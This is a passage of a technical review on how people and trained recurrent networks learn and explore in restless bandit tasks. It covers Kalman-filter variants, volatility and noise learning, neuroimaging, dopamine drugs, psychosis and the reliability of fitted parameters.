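Repetition mattered about fifty times as much as the difference in uncertainty, so a small error in how a model describes habit could easily outweigh φ or reverse its sign. Uncertainty also affected choices indirectly, because people relied more on win-stay, lose-shift when total uncertainty was high.

### Caution or pessimism

Results for the four-machine task conflict mainly because the models differ. Adding perseveration changed the answer both for similar players and for the original data. Results from the short games with forced choices and the six-machine game probably differ more because of the tasks. In the short games, the machines stayed the same and players could benefit from a discovery on the next few choices. In the six-machine game, players could lose money and discoveries soon lost their value.

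Part of that second difference may still come from the models. A player can avoid an unknown machine because they dislike uncertainty or because they expect the machine to be bad, and both motives can produce the same choices. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts assumed a neutral expectation, so the estimated value of a neglected machine returned towards zero francs. If players expected a loss from such machines, this model could represent their pessimism only as a penalty for uncertainty. Guo and Yu used the choices to estimate the value towards which neglected machines drifted, and found strong pessimism together with a strong attraction to uncertainty. Refitting the six-machine choices in the same way would show how much of the avoidance comes from a dislike of uncertainty. Asking players what they expect from a machine they haven't tried for a while would be a more direct test.

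## Learning how noisy and how changeable rewards are

Every filter described so far keeps the observation noise and the diffusion variance fixed throughout the game. But players can't see either variance and can judge them only from the payoffs.

### One bad payoff, two explanations

Suppose a player estimates that a machine's mean payoff is 64 points, and the machine then pays 20. The player knows that payoffs usually land within about 21 points of the estimate, but not why. The mean may move a lot, in steps of 20 points, with payoffs scattering only 4 points around it. Or the mean may hardly move, in steps of 2.8 points, with payoffs scattering 20 points around it.

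The estimate should drop to 22 for the fast-moving machine, where the gain settles at 0.96, but only to 58 for the noisy machine, where the gain settles at 0.13. The payoff of 20 is about equally surprising under both explanations, so it gives little evidence for one over the other.

The next payoff is more helpful, because a real change lasts whereas bad luck usually doesn't. If the player began by thinking the two explanations equally likely, a second payoff of 22 makes the fast-moving machine about 80 per cent probable, while a payoff of 62 makes the noisy machine about 88 per cent probable.

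The same information is present in a longer record. Two machines might give these payoffs:

- 50, 53, 58, 66, 70, 75
- 66, 50, 75, 53, 70, 58

The two records contain the same numbers, so they have the same average and spread. Only the order of the payoffs suggests that the first machine is drifting and the second is noisy. Drift and noise both make payoffs more variable, but drift makes successive payoffs more alike and noise makes them less alike. Piray and Daw (2021) base their account of learning on this difference.

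For a plain random walk, the changes from one payoff to the next show this most clearly. Each change is the machine's step, plus the new payoff's noise, minus the old payoff's noise. Its variance is therefore σd² + 2σo². Two successive changes share one noise term with opposite signs, since an unluckily low payoff makes the change before it too low and the change after it too high. Their covariance is −σo², so their correlation is

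−σo² / (σd² + 2σo²).

The correlation between one change in reward and the next is −0.5 for a slot machine whose rewards vary randomly around a fixed mean, and 0 for one whose mean drifts but whose rewards have no added noise. A learner who knew both the variance of these changes and the covariance between successive changes could solve for the drift variance, σd², and the noise variance, σo².

With the drift and noise of the four-machine task, the correlation between successive changes in a machine's payoff is −0.40. A learner relying on this correlation alone would need about 200 payoffs from one machine to be fairly sure that its mean payoff changes at all. Comparing payoffs further apart is quicker, because two payoffs ten trials apart typically differ by 10.5 points, compared with 5.7 if the mean were fixed.

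### A second delta rule, for drift

Piray and Daw introduced the volatile Kalman filter in 2020. It learns the diffusion variance, which they call volatility, but takes the observation noise as known. In the model, a machine's mean reward follows a random walk whose typical step size changes over time. On each trial, the precision of the steps, 1/σd², is multiplied by a random positive number that averages 1.

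Let d be the learner's current estimate of the diffusion variance. The belief variance v before a reward already includes d. When the reward arrives, the learner works out the gain k, the new mean m′ and the new variance v′ exactly as in the standard filter. The learner then works out s, an estimate of the squared step that the machine has just taken, and moves d towards it:

s = (m′ − m)² + (v − d) + v′ − 2(1 − k)(v − d)

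d′ = d + η(s − d).

The first term of s is the squared change in the estimate. The other terms allow for uncertainty about where the mean was before and after the step. The last line is a delta rule with a learning rate η between 0 and 1. Its prediction error is the squared step the learner infers minus the one they expected. The learner then adds d′ to v′ to get the belief variance for the next reward. If η is 0, the model is the standard Kalman filter.

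The next table starts with a player who has settled on a machine with the true drift and noise of the four-machine task, but without the pull towards 50. The machine gives a reward of 20 and then returns to 64, and η is 0.2.

| | Gain for this payoff | Belief mean | Estimated typical step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | – | 64.0 | 2.8 |
| After a payoff of 20 | 0.50 | 42.2 | 10.2 |
| After a payoff of 64 | 0.87 | 61.2 | 12.6 |

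The surprising payoff gets the same gain as any other, because the learner set that gain before seeing the payoff. The surprise instead raises the gain on the next trial, from 0.50 to 0.87. The standard filter would have kept its gain at 0.50 and ended with an estimate of 53.0. The main idea of Pearce and Hall's theory is that surprise speeds up later learning, and Piray and Daw present their model as a statistical basis for it.

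The table also shows how ignoring noise leads to error. The most likely explanation for this sequence is a single unusual payoff, but the volatile filter cannot represent it as extra noise. It treats the drop and the recovery as two large changes in value, and the next gain is 0.92.

The formula for s also overestimates drift when nothing unusual happens. A high payoff suggests that the mean has risen, but also that it was already higher than the learner had thought. The formula doesn't revise the earlier estimate, so it attributes too much of the change in the estimate to drift. With the settings in the table, a prediction error of the expected size gives an s of 15.7, twice the true diffusion variance. If η is small, the estimated step rises from the true 2.8 points to about 6, and the gain settles near 0.76 instead of 0.50.

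This makes the estimates only slightly worse, raising their typical error just before each payoff from 4.0 to 4.3 points. When Piray and Daw simulated the process the model assumes, the model's error was only 2.7 per cent larger than that of a much slower, nearly exact method. But a fitted value of d should not be read as a person's literal belief about how far the machines move.

### Fits to two sets of choices

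Piray and Daw fitted the binary version of the model to data from two earlier experiments with win-or-lose outcomes. They compared it with the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the standard Kalman filter and the hierarchical Gaussian filter, which also learns volatility.

In one experiment, 44 people had to learn whether to press a button for each of four kinds of face. The better response to each face reversed every 5 to 15 trials, over 120 trials per face. The volatile filter was the best model for 37 of the 44. In the other, 161 people decided whether to gamble based on a picture's category, and each category's chance of reward switched at least twice. The volatile filter was best for 102 people, and the standard filter came second, with about 30 per cent. Piray and Daw suggest that sensitivity to volatility mattered less in this task because it had fewer switches.

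These results are strong evidence against a fixed learning rate and against one that only falls with experience, but weaker evidence that people track volatility in this particular way. Both tasks changed in sudden switches, which none of the rival models assumed. After a switch, the fitted learning rate rose in 40 of the 44 people and in 64 per cent of the 161, but the volatile filter calculated those rates, and it is built to raise them after surprises.

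People in these tasks also saw which response was correct on every trial, so they did not have to choose an option to learn about it. In a bandit task, people see fewer payoffs per option, with gaps between them, which makes volatility harder to estimate.

Piray and Daw's recovery test recovered group averages reasonably well. For simulated groups with an average η of 0.20, the median estimate was 0.23. Estimates of β were consistently too high, at about 1.14 instead of 1.0. The published figures are for averages over 50 simulated players, so they do not show how well the method recovers one person's η.

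### Learning noise and drift together

In their 2021 model, Piray and Daw let both variances change and had the learner infer them together. No exact formula exists for this problem, so they used a particle filter. It keeps a large set of guesses about the drift and the noise, and runs a Kalman filter for each guess. After each reward, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the reward better. The opening example did the same with only two guesses.

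Noise and drift are competing explanations, because any surprise that the learner attributes to noise no longer counts as evidence of drift. Piray and Daw ran simulations with low and high levels of each variance. The full model, which estimated both, learned faster when drift increased and more slowly when noise increased. A learner that could not adjust its estimate of noise mistook noise for drift, so it learned faster when noise increased. A learner that could not adjust its estimate of drift learned more slowly when drift increased. Ignoring one source therefore reverses its effect on learning instead of just removing it. Piray later showed that, by the same logic, such a learner would explore the wrong machines.

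Animal experiments support the joint model over one that learns volatility alone. When food stops following a light, animals take longer to stop expecting it if it had followed the light on only half of the trials than if it had followed every time. A learner that considers only volatility would treat the irregular food as a sign of frequent change and give up the expectation faster. The joint model attributes the irregularity mainly to noise, so it learns slowly. The model also explains Hall and Pearce's result, in which a few trials without shock, after long and regular training, sped up later learning. It treats the interruption of a regular pattern as a sign of change and so learns faster.

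### Do people separate the two?

Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, tested this with 2,532 people online. Players moved a bucket to catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird. The bird moved between drops, and wind blew the bags off course. The researchers varied the bird's movement and the wind independently across four blocks. Players placed the bucket before every drop, so the researchers could estimate a learning rate without fitting a learning model, by dividing each movement of the bucket by the last prediction error.

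On average, players learned faster when the bird moved more and slower when the wind was stronger, as in an earlier study by Piray and Daw. They knew from the story that both the bird's movement and the wind affected the outcomes, but not how strongly.

Fang and Piray also looked for people with the predicted reversals. They classified 349 players as blind to noise, 315 as blind to volatility, and 526 as responding correctly to both. More than half of the players fitted none of these groups. Some people would show a reversal by chance because each person's effects are measured imprecisely, so the 26 per cent classified as blind to noise or volatility may not all have a selective blindness. Testing the same people twice would show how many reversals persist.

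Win-or-lose rewards need a different design, because in an ordinary task their scatter depends on the chance of winning. *Inferring the causes of noise from binary outcomes* uses a hidden state that can switch and outcomes that do not always match it. People again learned faster when the state switched more often and more slowly when outcomes were noisier. Fang and Piray repeated this kind of test with 723 people, who searched for treasure that a sea lion had left on one of two sides of a beach. Waves sometimes moved the treasure to the other side. The average effects were in the predicted directions, and a version in which players avoided losses gave the same result. But the learning rates came from a fitted model that already separates switching from noise, so they are weaker evidence than the bucket movements.

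Pulcu and Browning, in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, found a different pattern in people's choices. Seventy people chose between two shapes over six blocks of 60 trials. Each choice brought a win and a loss, and people also saw what the other shape would have given. The researchers varied drift and noise separately, at levels where high drift and high noise produced a similar range of outcomes. People learned faster when drift was high, but noise had no consistent effect. When drift was low, more noise made them learn faster, although they should have learned more slowly.

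Pulcu and Browning compared people with a Bayesian learner that estimates both the noise and the volatility of rewards. Removing its ability to adapt to either one did not reproduce the human pattern, but making its estimates coarser did, particularly its estimates of noise. The coarser learner tended to classify noisy periods as volatile. However, Pulcu and Browning fitted the degree of coarseness to each person's choices and did not fit the other versions this way, so the better match is partly a result of fitting.

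The conflict may arise because participants knew different things beforehand. In the bird and sea lion tasks, the instructions described both causes. Pulcu and Browning's players knew only that the best option might change. They also responded by choosing between two shapes, which gives much less information about a person's estimate than the position of a bucket.

### Other worlds the learner might assume

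The hierarchical Gaussian filter, which Christoph Mathys and colleagues developed, is the most widely used alternative. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* describes its usual three levels as the outcomes, the chances of those outcomes, and the volatility that makes the chances change. Like the volatile Kalman filter, it assumes that drift speeds up and slows down. In the notation used here, a hidden quantity x follows a random walk of its own, and the diffusion variance is

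σd² = exp(κx + ω),

where κ and ω are constants. The exponential keeps the variance positive. Further levels can be added above x, which the volatile filter does not allow, but the updating rule needs an extra approximation.

That approximation sometimes fails. Piray and Daw simulated 1,000 sequences from the process the hierarchical filter assumes and gave it the correct parameters. In 82 of them, the filter produced a negative variance, which is impossible. In the rest, its error was 21.4 per cent larger than that of a nearly exact method.

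With continuous rewards, a shock raises the estimated volatility and so the next learning rate. With win-or-lose rewards, there are two learning rates to consider, one for the hidden value that the filter updates and one for the predicted chance of winning. In Piray and Daw's simulations, the first had an average correlation of −0.74 with estimated volatility. The second rises after a switch, but it does so even if volatility is held fixed, so its rise doesn't show that someone has inferred more volatility.

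Change-point models assume that a machine stays put for a while and then jumps. Matthew Nassar and colleagues (2010) studied people in a world of this kind, where they predicted a number from noisy examples and its mean occasionally jumped. If Ω is the probability that a jump has just happened, the learner should mix two responses. After a jump, the old estimate is useless and the best new one is about equal to the reward. Without a jump, the usual gain k applies. The learning rate for that reward is therefore

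Ω + (1 − Ω)k.

Suppose payoffs scatter by 4 points, each trial has a 5 per cent chance of a jump to anywhere between 1 and 100, and the player has seen enough payoffs for k to be 0.1.

| Size of prediction error | Probability of a jump, Ω | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 44 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In this model, a surprising reward changes the learning rate for that same reward, whereas in the volatile Kalman filter it changes only the rate for the next one. Once the player is certain that a jump has happened, they have in effect seen one payoff from a new machine, so the next two learning rates are about 1/2 and 1/3.

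People can learn as if values jump or as if they drift, if they know which assumption fits. In one study, 30 people predicted the direction of a beam that they knew would sometimes jump, and another 30 predicted a beam that they knew would drift. Learning rates rose steeply with the size of the error when the beam jumped, but were similar for moderate and large errors when it drifted. A change-point model described all 30 people in the jumping task better than a random-walk model did, but only 3 of the 30 in the drifting task. People also chose between a narrow and a wide paddle to catch the beam. They switched to the wide one for only about two trials after a jump, but for nearly ten after the beam became noisier, so they could tell a jump from an increase in noise.

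In the dynamic belief model, an option's win rate stays the same on each trial with probability γ and otherwise resets to a new rate drawn from the original distribution. Suppose a player is sure that a machine has been winning 90 per cent of the time, γ is 0.81, and every win rate is equally likely after a reset. The player's learning rate for the next outcome is 0.28, whether it is a win or a loss. The learning rate for the outcome after that is 0.30 following a win but 0.43 following a loss, because a loss makes it more likely that the win rate has reset. The constant-rate approximation to this model uses the same learning rate in both cases.

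The next table compares what one very surprising reward does in each model.

| Model | Learning rate for that reward | Learning rate for the next reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Kalman filter | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Volatile Kalman filter | Unaffected | Rises |
| Hierarchical Gaussian filter, continuous rewards | Unaffected | Rises |
| Joint learning of noise and drift | Can rise or fall | Rises if the learner suspects drift, falls if noise |
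| Change-point model | Rises, up to 1 | About 1/2 after a clear jump |
| Dynamic belief model, wins and losses | Unaffected | Rises |

### When the extra parameters are worth having

In the four-machine task, drift and noise are constant and the same for every machine. A player who learned both would end up with a filter whose drift and noise settings barely change, so estimating a single ratio of drift to noise would capture most of what the player had learned. Models that include this learning could improve the fit only in the early trials or when the player mistook unlucky payoffs for a real change.

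Models that learn how noisy and how changeable rewards are have more to explain when the rate of change varies. When it varied, Pulcu and Browning's coarse Bayesian learner, which had five parameters, had an average BIC of 235, where lower is better. A delta rule with three parameters scored 246, and one with separate parameters for every block scored 281. By the usual BIC formula, with 360 choices per person, the Bayesian learner typically gave a person's choice a probability of about 0.75, compared with about 0.73 for the three-parameter rule. That gain outweighs the BIC penalty for two extra parameters, but the comparison did not include a standard Kalman filter.

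A model with one parameter for forgetting can be enough to describe people's choices. Zhang and Yu, in *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning*, analysed 451 people who each played 20 short games with four options. People were told, correctly, that the win rates were fixed within each game. The dynamic belief model still predicted their choices better than a model that assumed fixed rates, under every choice rule tested that requires an estimate of those rates. The estimated γ was 0.81, as if people expected the win rates to reset about every five trials. Like a fitted diffusion variance, γ may reflect forgetting instead of a belief about change. Yi, Steyvers and Lee (2009), in *Modeling Human Performance in Restless Bandits with Particle Filters*, likewise found that a simple particle filter accounted for most of the differences between people, in bandit tasks with both sudden and gradual changes.

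A Bayesian model of change may also lose its advantage if people don't know to expect changes. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts repeated their six-machine game but told one group nothing about how the machines worked and another everything except that the chances could jump. For these players, the Bayesian learner fitted no better than ordinary reinforcement learning, and questionnaires after the game showed that they had not noticed the jumps.

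Choices may not distinguish the models even in tasks designed to vary volatility. *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* found no significant difference between stable and volatile blocks in the trial-by-trial learning rates from three models. The models also performed too similarly to be reliably separated from one another or from the Rescorla-Wagner rule. A task in which people predict a number before every outcome, such as the bird task, directly measures how far each surprise moved their estimate. Choices alone reveal an update only if it is large enough to change which option the person picks.

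## Using the fitted model to compare brains, patients and neural networks

A fitted Kalman filter gives a belief mean, a belief variance and a prediction error for every trial, along with values of β, φ and ρ for each person. Imaging researchers look for brain signals that match the trial-by-trial numbers. Studies of drugs, patients and artificial networks mostly compare the parameters.

### Turning beliefs into predictors of brain activity

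Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag nerve cell activity by several seconds. The scanner divides the brain into many thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and records a signal from each every two or three seconds.

To look for prediction errors, the analyst runs the filter on a player's choices and payoffs, which gives one prediction error per trial. The analyst then builds a time course with a spike at each moment when a payoff appeared, makes each spike as tall as that trial's prediction error, and blurs the spikes to imitate the slow response of the blood. A regression fits the signal in each voxel:

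signal = b₀ + b₁ × (payoff shown) + b₂ × (prediction error) + noise.

If b₂ is reliably above zero across players, the voxel was more active when payoffs were better than the model's estimate. The same method works for belief means and belief standard deviations, with the spikes placed at the moment of choice.

Daw and colleagues used the softmax fit to compare the model with brain activity in their 14 players. Prediction errors correlated with activity in the striatum, a deep brain structure that receives a lot of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low behind the forehead, rose with the probability the model gave to the player's choice.

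These maps are not evidence for the filter over a simpler rule, because with the fitted gain of 0.99, a delta rule would have given nearly the same prediction errors.

The arbitrary scale of the filter's variances does not matter in this kind of analysis. If an analyst doubles every belief standard deviation, the regression halves the weight and fits just as well, so the map stays the same. The scale does matter when researchers compare weights between people whose beliefs may differ in scale.

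### Choices that the model labels exploratory

Daw and colleagues called a choice exploitative if the player picked the machine with the highest belief mean, and exploratory otherwise. This gave 2,646 exploitative and 1,515 exploratory choices. During exploratory choices, there was more activity in the right frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, and in both intraparietal sulci, which are grooves further back. The researchers ran a further regression to check that neither switching machines nor slower responses explained the difference better.

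Whether a choice is labelled exploratory or exploitative depends on the fitted settings. If a player leaves a machine after one poor payoff, a filter with a gain of 0.99 may rank that machine below its rival, so the move counts as exploitative. With a gain of 0.49, which suits the task's true drift, the machine may still rank first, so the same move counts as exploratory.

Chakroun and colleagues repeated the comparison with 31 men and a different model, one that used the true drift and noise and included an exploration bonus and perseveration. Exploratory choices were again associated with more activity in the intraparietal sulcus and in areas that they call frontopolar, so the broad result held under both models. They also found more activity in the anterior insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, two regions that respond to conspicuous events and to conflict between possible responses.

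Both papers use the same name for the active region at the front of the brain, but the locations match only loosely. In the standard coordinates that both papers report, the right-hand peak in the later study is about 34 millimetres from the 2006 peak, although the later study's activity may extend forward from its peak.

It is also unclear what the extra activity represents. In an exploratory choice, the chosen machine has a lower belief mean than the best alternative and usually a higher belief standard deviation, and the choice probably involves more conflict. When Chakroun and colleagues replaced the labels with the chosen machine's mean and standard deviation, they got largely the same maps. They also found no difference in brain activity between directed exploratory choices, in which the man picked the most uncertain machine, and random ones.

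Daw and colleagues read their result as a sign that people explore by overriding a tendency to exploit. They saw it as a problem for theories with an exploration bonus, in which people combine value and information into a single number before choosing. Their case has weakened because a later refit of the same choices, using a model that included perseveration, favored a bonus.

### Relative and total uncertainty in the brain

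An uncertainty bonus requires the brain to compare how uncertain two options are, while Thompson sampling requires their total uncertainty. In 2020, *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* looked for the two quantities separately. In the scanner, 31 people chose between two options, each labelled safe or risky. A safe option paid the same amount throughout a block, and a risky one paid amounts that varied around a fixed mean.

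When one option is safe and the other is risky, swapping them reverses the sign of the relative uncertainty but leaves the total uncertainty unchanged. Replacing two safe options with two risky ones changes only the total. People leaned towards the risky option when the other was safe, as an uncertainty bonus predicts. Their choices were also less sensitive to value when both options were risky than when both were safe, though this effect was weak (p = 0.07).

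The imaging results are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. A whole-brain search found no area where activity rose reliably with relative uncertainty. The researchers then examined two regions that an earlier study by David Badre and colleagues had identified. In the right rostrolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal pole, activity followed relative but not total uncertainty, and the two effects differed significantly (p = 0.006). In the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, higher up and further back, activity followed total uncertainty, but this effect did not differ significantly from that of relative uncertainty (p = 0.09).

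Choosing the spots in advance from independent data is sound, but only the rostrolateral region passed the direct test of responding more to one kind of uncertainty than to the other. The dorsolateral spot is about 7 millimetres from the right-hand peak that Chakroun and colleagues call frontopolar, so some of the activity they found during exploratory choices might reflect total uncertainty.

Rostrolateral activity also helped to predict trial-to-trial variation in directed exploration, and dorsolateral activity helped to predict variation in random exploration. Both results are correlations. The 2020 paper also cites an experiment in which magnetic stimulation of the right rostrolateral prefrontal cortex affected directed exploration but not random exploration. This is stronger evidence that the region contributes to directed exploration, because the experimenters changed the brain activity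 themselves.

These results do not show that the brain computes variances as a Kalman filter does. The means were fixed within each block, so a count of how often each option had been chosen would have given much the same signal.

### Dopamine drugs

Each man in Chakroun and colleagues' study played once after 150 milligrams of L-dopa, once after 2 milligrams of haloperidol, and once after a placebo. The body makes dopamine from L-dopa, while haloperidol blocks one type of dopamine receptor. Neither the men nor the staff knew which session was which. The researchers expected L-dopa to increase both directed and random exploration and haloperidol to reduce both.

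L-dopa had the opposite effect on directed exploration, and haloperidol had no measurable effect. The table shows each drug's effect on the group averages, compared with placebo.

| Parameter | L-dopa | Haloperidol |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse temperature, β | No clear change | No clear change |
| Exploration bonus, φ | Lower | No clear change |
| Perseveration, ρ | No clear change | No clear change |

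The drugs had no significant effect on earnings, on how often the men chose the best machine or on how often they switched. L-dopa changed which machines they chose, with directed choices falling by 2.8 percentage points, or eight to nine of the 300 trials. When every machine has the same drift and noise, the most uncertain one is nearly always the one left unplayed longest, so this result hardly depends on the scale of φ.

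The interpretation is less secure. The filter had the same settings in all three sessions, so the fit could not reveal any change in learning. If a man on L-dopa remembered a machine's poor payoffs for longer, he would also go back to it less often, and this would appear in the model as a lower φ. Chakroun and colleagues suggest that L-dopa may have increased the influence of recent rewards.

Haloperidol's lack of effect doesn't rule out a role for the receptors it blocks. At low doses, the drug can increase dopamine release by blocking receptors that normally limit it, and this may offset the effect of blocking receptors elsewhere.

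The scans did little to explain the L-dopa effect. The drug did not change activity during exploratory choices or the brain's response to prediction errors. After these planned tests found no effect, the researchers added up the belief standard deviations of all four machines and looked for brain activity that followed the total. This relationship was weaker under L-dopa in the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, but the difference survived correction for searching the whole brain at only one spot, in the left posterior insula. On placebo alone, the relationship did not survive this correction anywhere. The idea that L-dopa dulls the brain's response to growing uncertainty is therefore a hypothesis to test in a new experiment.

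Antonius Wiehler and colleagues reported in 2021 that frequent gamblers also had a lower φ than matched controls, with similar β and ρ. This resembles the effect of L-dopa, but a comparison between groups cannot show whether dopamine caused the difference or whether the difference came before the gambling.

### Early psychosis

Chen and colleagues gave their three-image restless bandit to 75 people with early psychosis and 68 controls. The patients earned about as much as the controls, but they switched images more often after both wins and losses, and chose the best image less often.

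A separate analysis used only the order of the choices. It applied a hidden Markov model, which infers unseen states from a sequence of events, to divide the choices into periods of sticking with one image and periods of trying several. In the first session, 37 per cent of patients' trials fell in periods of trying several images, compared with 27 per cent of controls' trials. Patients stopped sticking with an image sooner than controls, but once they were trying several, they settled on one again as readily as controls. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against the common view that patients switch because they fail to learn which options are good.

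In the Kalman-filter fit, patients had a higher φ (p = 0.008) and a slightly lower β (p = 0.053). The two groups had similar perseveration. In simulations, a higher φ and a lower β each produced more exploration, so two people could switch equally often for different reasons.

Chen and colleagues call a high φ "uncertainty intolerance", whereas Chakroun and colleagues call it directed exploration. We cannot tell from the choices alone whether a high φ reflects discomfort, as the first name suggests, or a sensible strategy, as the second does.

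Another difficulty is that the filter's learning rate is fixed at 0.46 for an image in constant use, far above the 0.05 or so that suited the task. If an image has an estimated win rate of 70 per cent, a single loss lowers the model's estimate to 38 per cent. A learner who knew how slowly the win rates changed would lower it only to about 66 per cent.

The effect on φ is even larger, because this model multiplies φ by the belief variance instead of the standard deviation. The variance is about 0.21 for an image the player chooses constantly, and grows by about 0.09 with every trial on which the player doesn't choose it, so it is close to 1 after ten such trials. The bonus is therefore almost proportional to the time since the player last chose the image. For a learner with the true rate of change, the belief standard deviation would rise only from 12 to 14 percentage points over the same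 ten trials.

So the patients' higher φ shows that they tended to return sooner to images they had left. They may have felt more uncertain about those images, or been equally uncertain but disliked it more. They may also have learned at a different speed from the controls. Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which people with psychosis overestimated how fast things change, but their model gives everyone the same learning rate, so such a difference can only appear in φ and β. Fitting the diffusion variance separately for each person, or at least for each group, would help to distinguish these explanations.

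The filter fit both groups better than two delta-rule models with habits. However, neither delta-rule model had a bonus for neglected images, so the comparison doesn't show that the filter fit better because of its changing learning rate.

### Three subgroups

Chen and colleagues then pooled patients and controls and grouped them by five scores: φ, β, and results on tests of processing speed, verbal memory and reasoning. They repeatedly merged the most similar people or groups and stopped when three groups remained.

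| Group | People | Typical profile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | Low φ, high β, best test scores |
| 2 | 23 | High φ, slow processing, weak verbal memory |
| 3 | 48 | Low β, weakest test scores overall |

All three groups contained both patients and controls, though most members of group 1 were controls. Patients in group 3 had more severe negative symptoms (a lack of motivation and emotional expression) than patients in group 1. Patients in group 2 were more likely to have been in psychiatric hospital several times.

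The groups are not sharply separated. Their silhouette score, a measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1, was 0.24. The researchers compared solutions with two to six groups, and three groups scored best. But the measures they used cannot be calculated for a single group, so they could not test whether people vary along a continuum. Three of the five scores came from ordinary cognitive tests, so the division partly reflects general ability.

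The clinical evidence for β is somewhat better than for φ. Across all patients, a lower β went with more severe negative symptoms, while φ had no significant correlation with symptoms or everyday functioning. Other work even suggests the opposite sign for φ, since Waltz and colleagues identified a subgroup of patients with schizophrenia who strongly avoided uncertain options in short games with stable machines.

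### Whether the parameters describe a person

To sort patients into types or relate φ to their symptoms, researchers need a parameter that ranks people in much the same order each time it is measured. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) tested this in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* with 236 people, 175 of whom returned after six weeks. Everyone played a restless bandit with four options, Gershman's task with two options, and a version of Robert Wilson's task that begins with forced choices.

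The next table gives the reliability of the parameters between the two sessions. A value of 1 would mean that the differences between people were exactly the same in both sessions, and 0 would mean that the differences in one session were unrelated to those in the other.

| Task | Effect of value on choice | Directed exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Restless bandit | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Gershman's task | 0.47 | 0.51 |
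| Forced choices first | 0.11 | 0.30 |

The proportion of trials on which people switched was more reliable (0.56 to 0.69) than any of the parameters. Reliability was low for the forced-choice task because its parameters are differences between long and short games, and the difference between two noisy estimates is mostly noise.

Poor reliability makes real relationships look weaker. Suppose φ has a true correlation of 0.3 with anxiety, and the reliability is 0.51 for φ and 0.8 for the anxiety questionnaire. The observed correlation would then be about 0.19. A study would need about 215 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, compared with 85 if both measures were perfectly reliable.

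Directed exploration in the restless bandit correlated at 0.39 with directed exploration in Gershman's task, but the forced-choice task had little in common with either. Witte and colleagues then simplified the models and extracted what the tasks shared. The resulting factor for the effect of value was stable, with a correlation of 0.78 between sessions. The factor for directed exploration was much less satisfactory, because it came almost entirely from the restless bandit and a model containing both factors could be estimated properly only for the second session.

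Neither factor was significantly related to self-reported curiosity, openness, mood, anxiety or depression. Both correlated with working memory (0.37 for the effect of value and 0.16 for directed exploration). People with better working memory also reported less anxiety and depression. If a study links exploration to psychiatric symptoms without measuring working memory, the link might therefore be due to memory.

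These null results do not contradict the findings on psychosis, because none of the questionnaires measured psychotic symptoms. They are harder to reconcile with the link Fan and colleagues found between somatic anxiety and directed exploration. But Fan and colleagues tested 985 people, so they could detect a relationship too small to show up reliably in a sample of 236.

The model fitted to the restless-bandit data contained only value and uncertainty, and leaving out perseveration pushes φ down. This may partly explain why the average φ was negative (−0.41 in the first session and −0.47 in the second), which made people seem to avoid uncertainty. If some people consistently repeat choices out of habit more than others, part of the reliable variation in φ could also be variation in habit. Refitting the same data with a perseveration term, ρ, would show how much of the directed-exploration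 factor remains.

### Networks trained to play

Artificial neural networks can also play restless bandits, and researchers can fit the Kalman filter to the networks' choices just as they would to people's. These networks are rewarded during training for earning points, unlike networks trained to predict human behavior.

Tuzsus and colleagues compared 24 designs of recurrent network. The best design used internal units with a longer memory and some random noise in their calculations. Each network trained on 50,000 games of 300 trials. The researchers then froze its connections, so any further learning could come only from changes in the units' activity. Thirty networks of the best design then played the same games as the men in the placebo sessions of Chakroun and colleagues.

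The networks earned about as much as the men but switched machines on only 14.5 per cent of trials, compared with 31.5 per cent for the men. In the fitted model, the typical network had a perseveration value of 16.6, against 9.7 for the typical man. Its φ, which measures attraction to uncertainty, was slightly negative at −0.23, while the typical man's was 1.32. A player can therefore earn about as much as people do in this task without being attracted to uncertainty.

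These networks had 48 internal units. *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* (Flimm, Tuzsus and colleagues, 2025) describes larger ones, with up to 576 units, trained to test whether directed exploration requires more computing capacity. The table compares the smallest and largest networks with the men. Regret is the number of points a player lost compared with always choosing the machine with the highest payoff. All figures are averages except the smallest networks' φ, which is the median from the earlier study.

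| | 48 units | 576 units | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 1,394 | 1,209 | 1,390 |
| Trials with a switch | 15.0% | 12.9% | 29.0% |
| Inverse temperature, β | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Exploration bonus, φ | −0.23 | 0.80 | 1.48 |

The exploration bonus rose with network size but reliably differed from zero only in the largest networks. These networks switched less than the small ones but were more likely to switch to an uncertain machine. Their perseveration remained above the human level (15.9 compared with 10.9), although it depended more on the latest choice and less on earlier ones. The improvement in regret was too uncertain to establish that larger networks play better. Among the largest networks, those with a higher φ did not do significantly better.

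A mismatch in the filter's settings affects the comparison with people. Flimm and colleagues give the diffusion variance as 2.8, which is the standard deviation of the steps in the original task. They took the fits for people and for the smallest networks from the earlier paper, which gives the variance as 4. If the fits used the printed values, the belief standard deviations for the larger networks are too small relative to those for people. The larger networks would then need a φ about 1.25 times as high to give the same bonus in points to an option left unchosen for ten trials. On the scale used for people, the largest networks' φ of 0.80 would be roughly 0.64, further from the human average. The mismatch doesn't affect the rise in φ from 64 to 576 units, because all those networks had the same settings.

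The filter also may not describe how the networks learn. They were trained on games with a diffusion variance of 10, which favors relying on recent payoffs more than the fitted filter does. As with people, a difference in learning may have shown up in the fit as a difference in φ or β.

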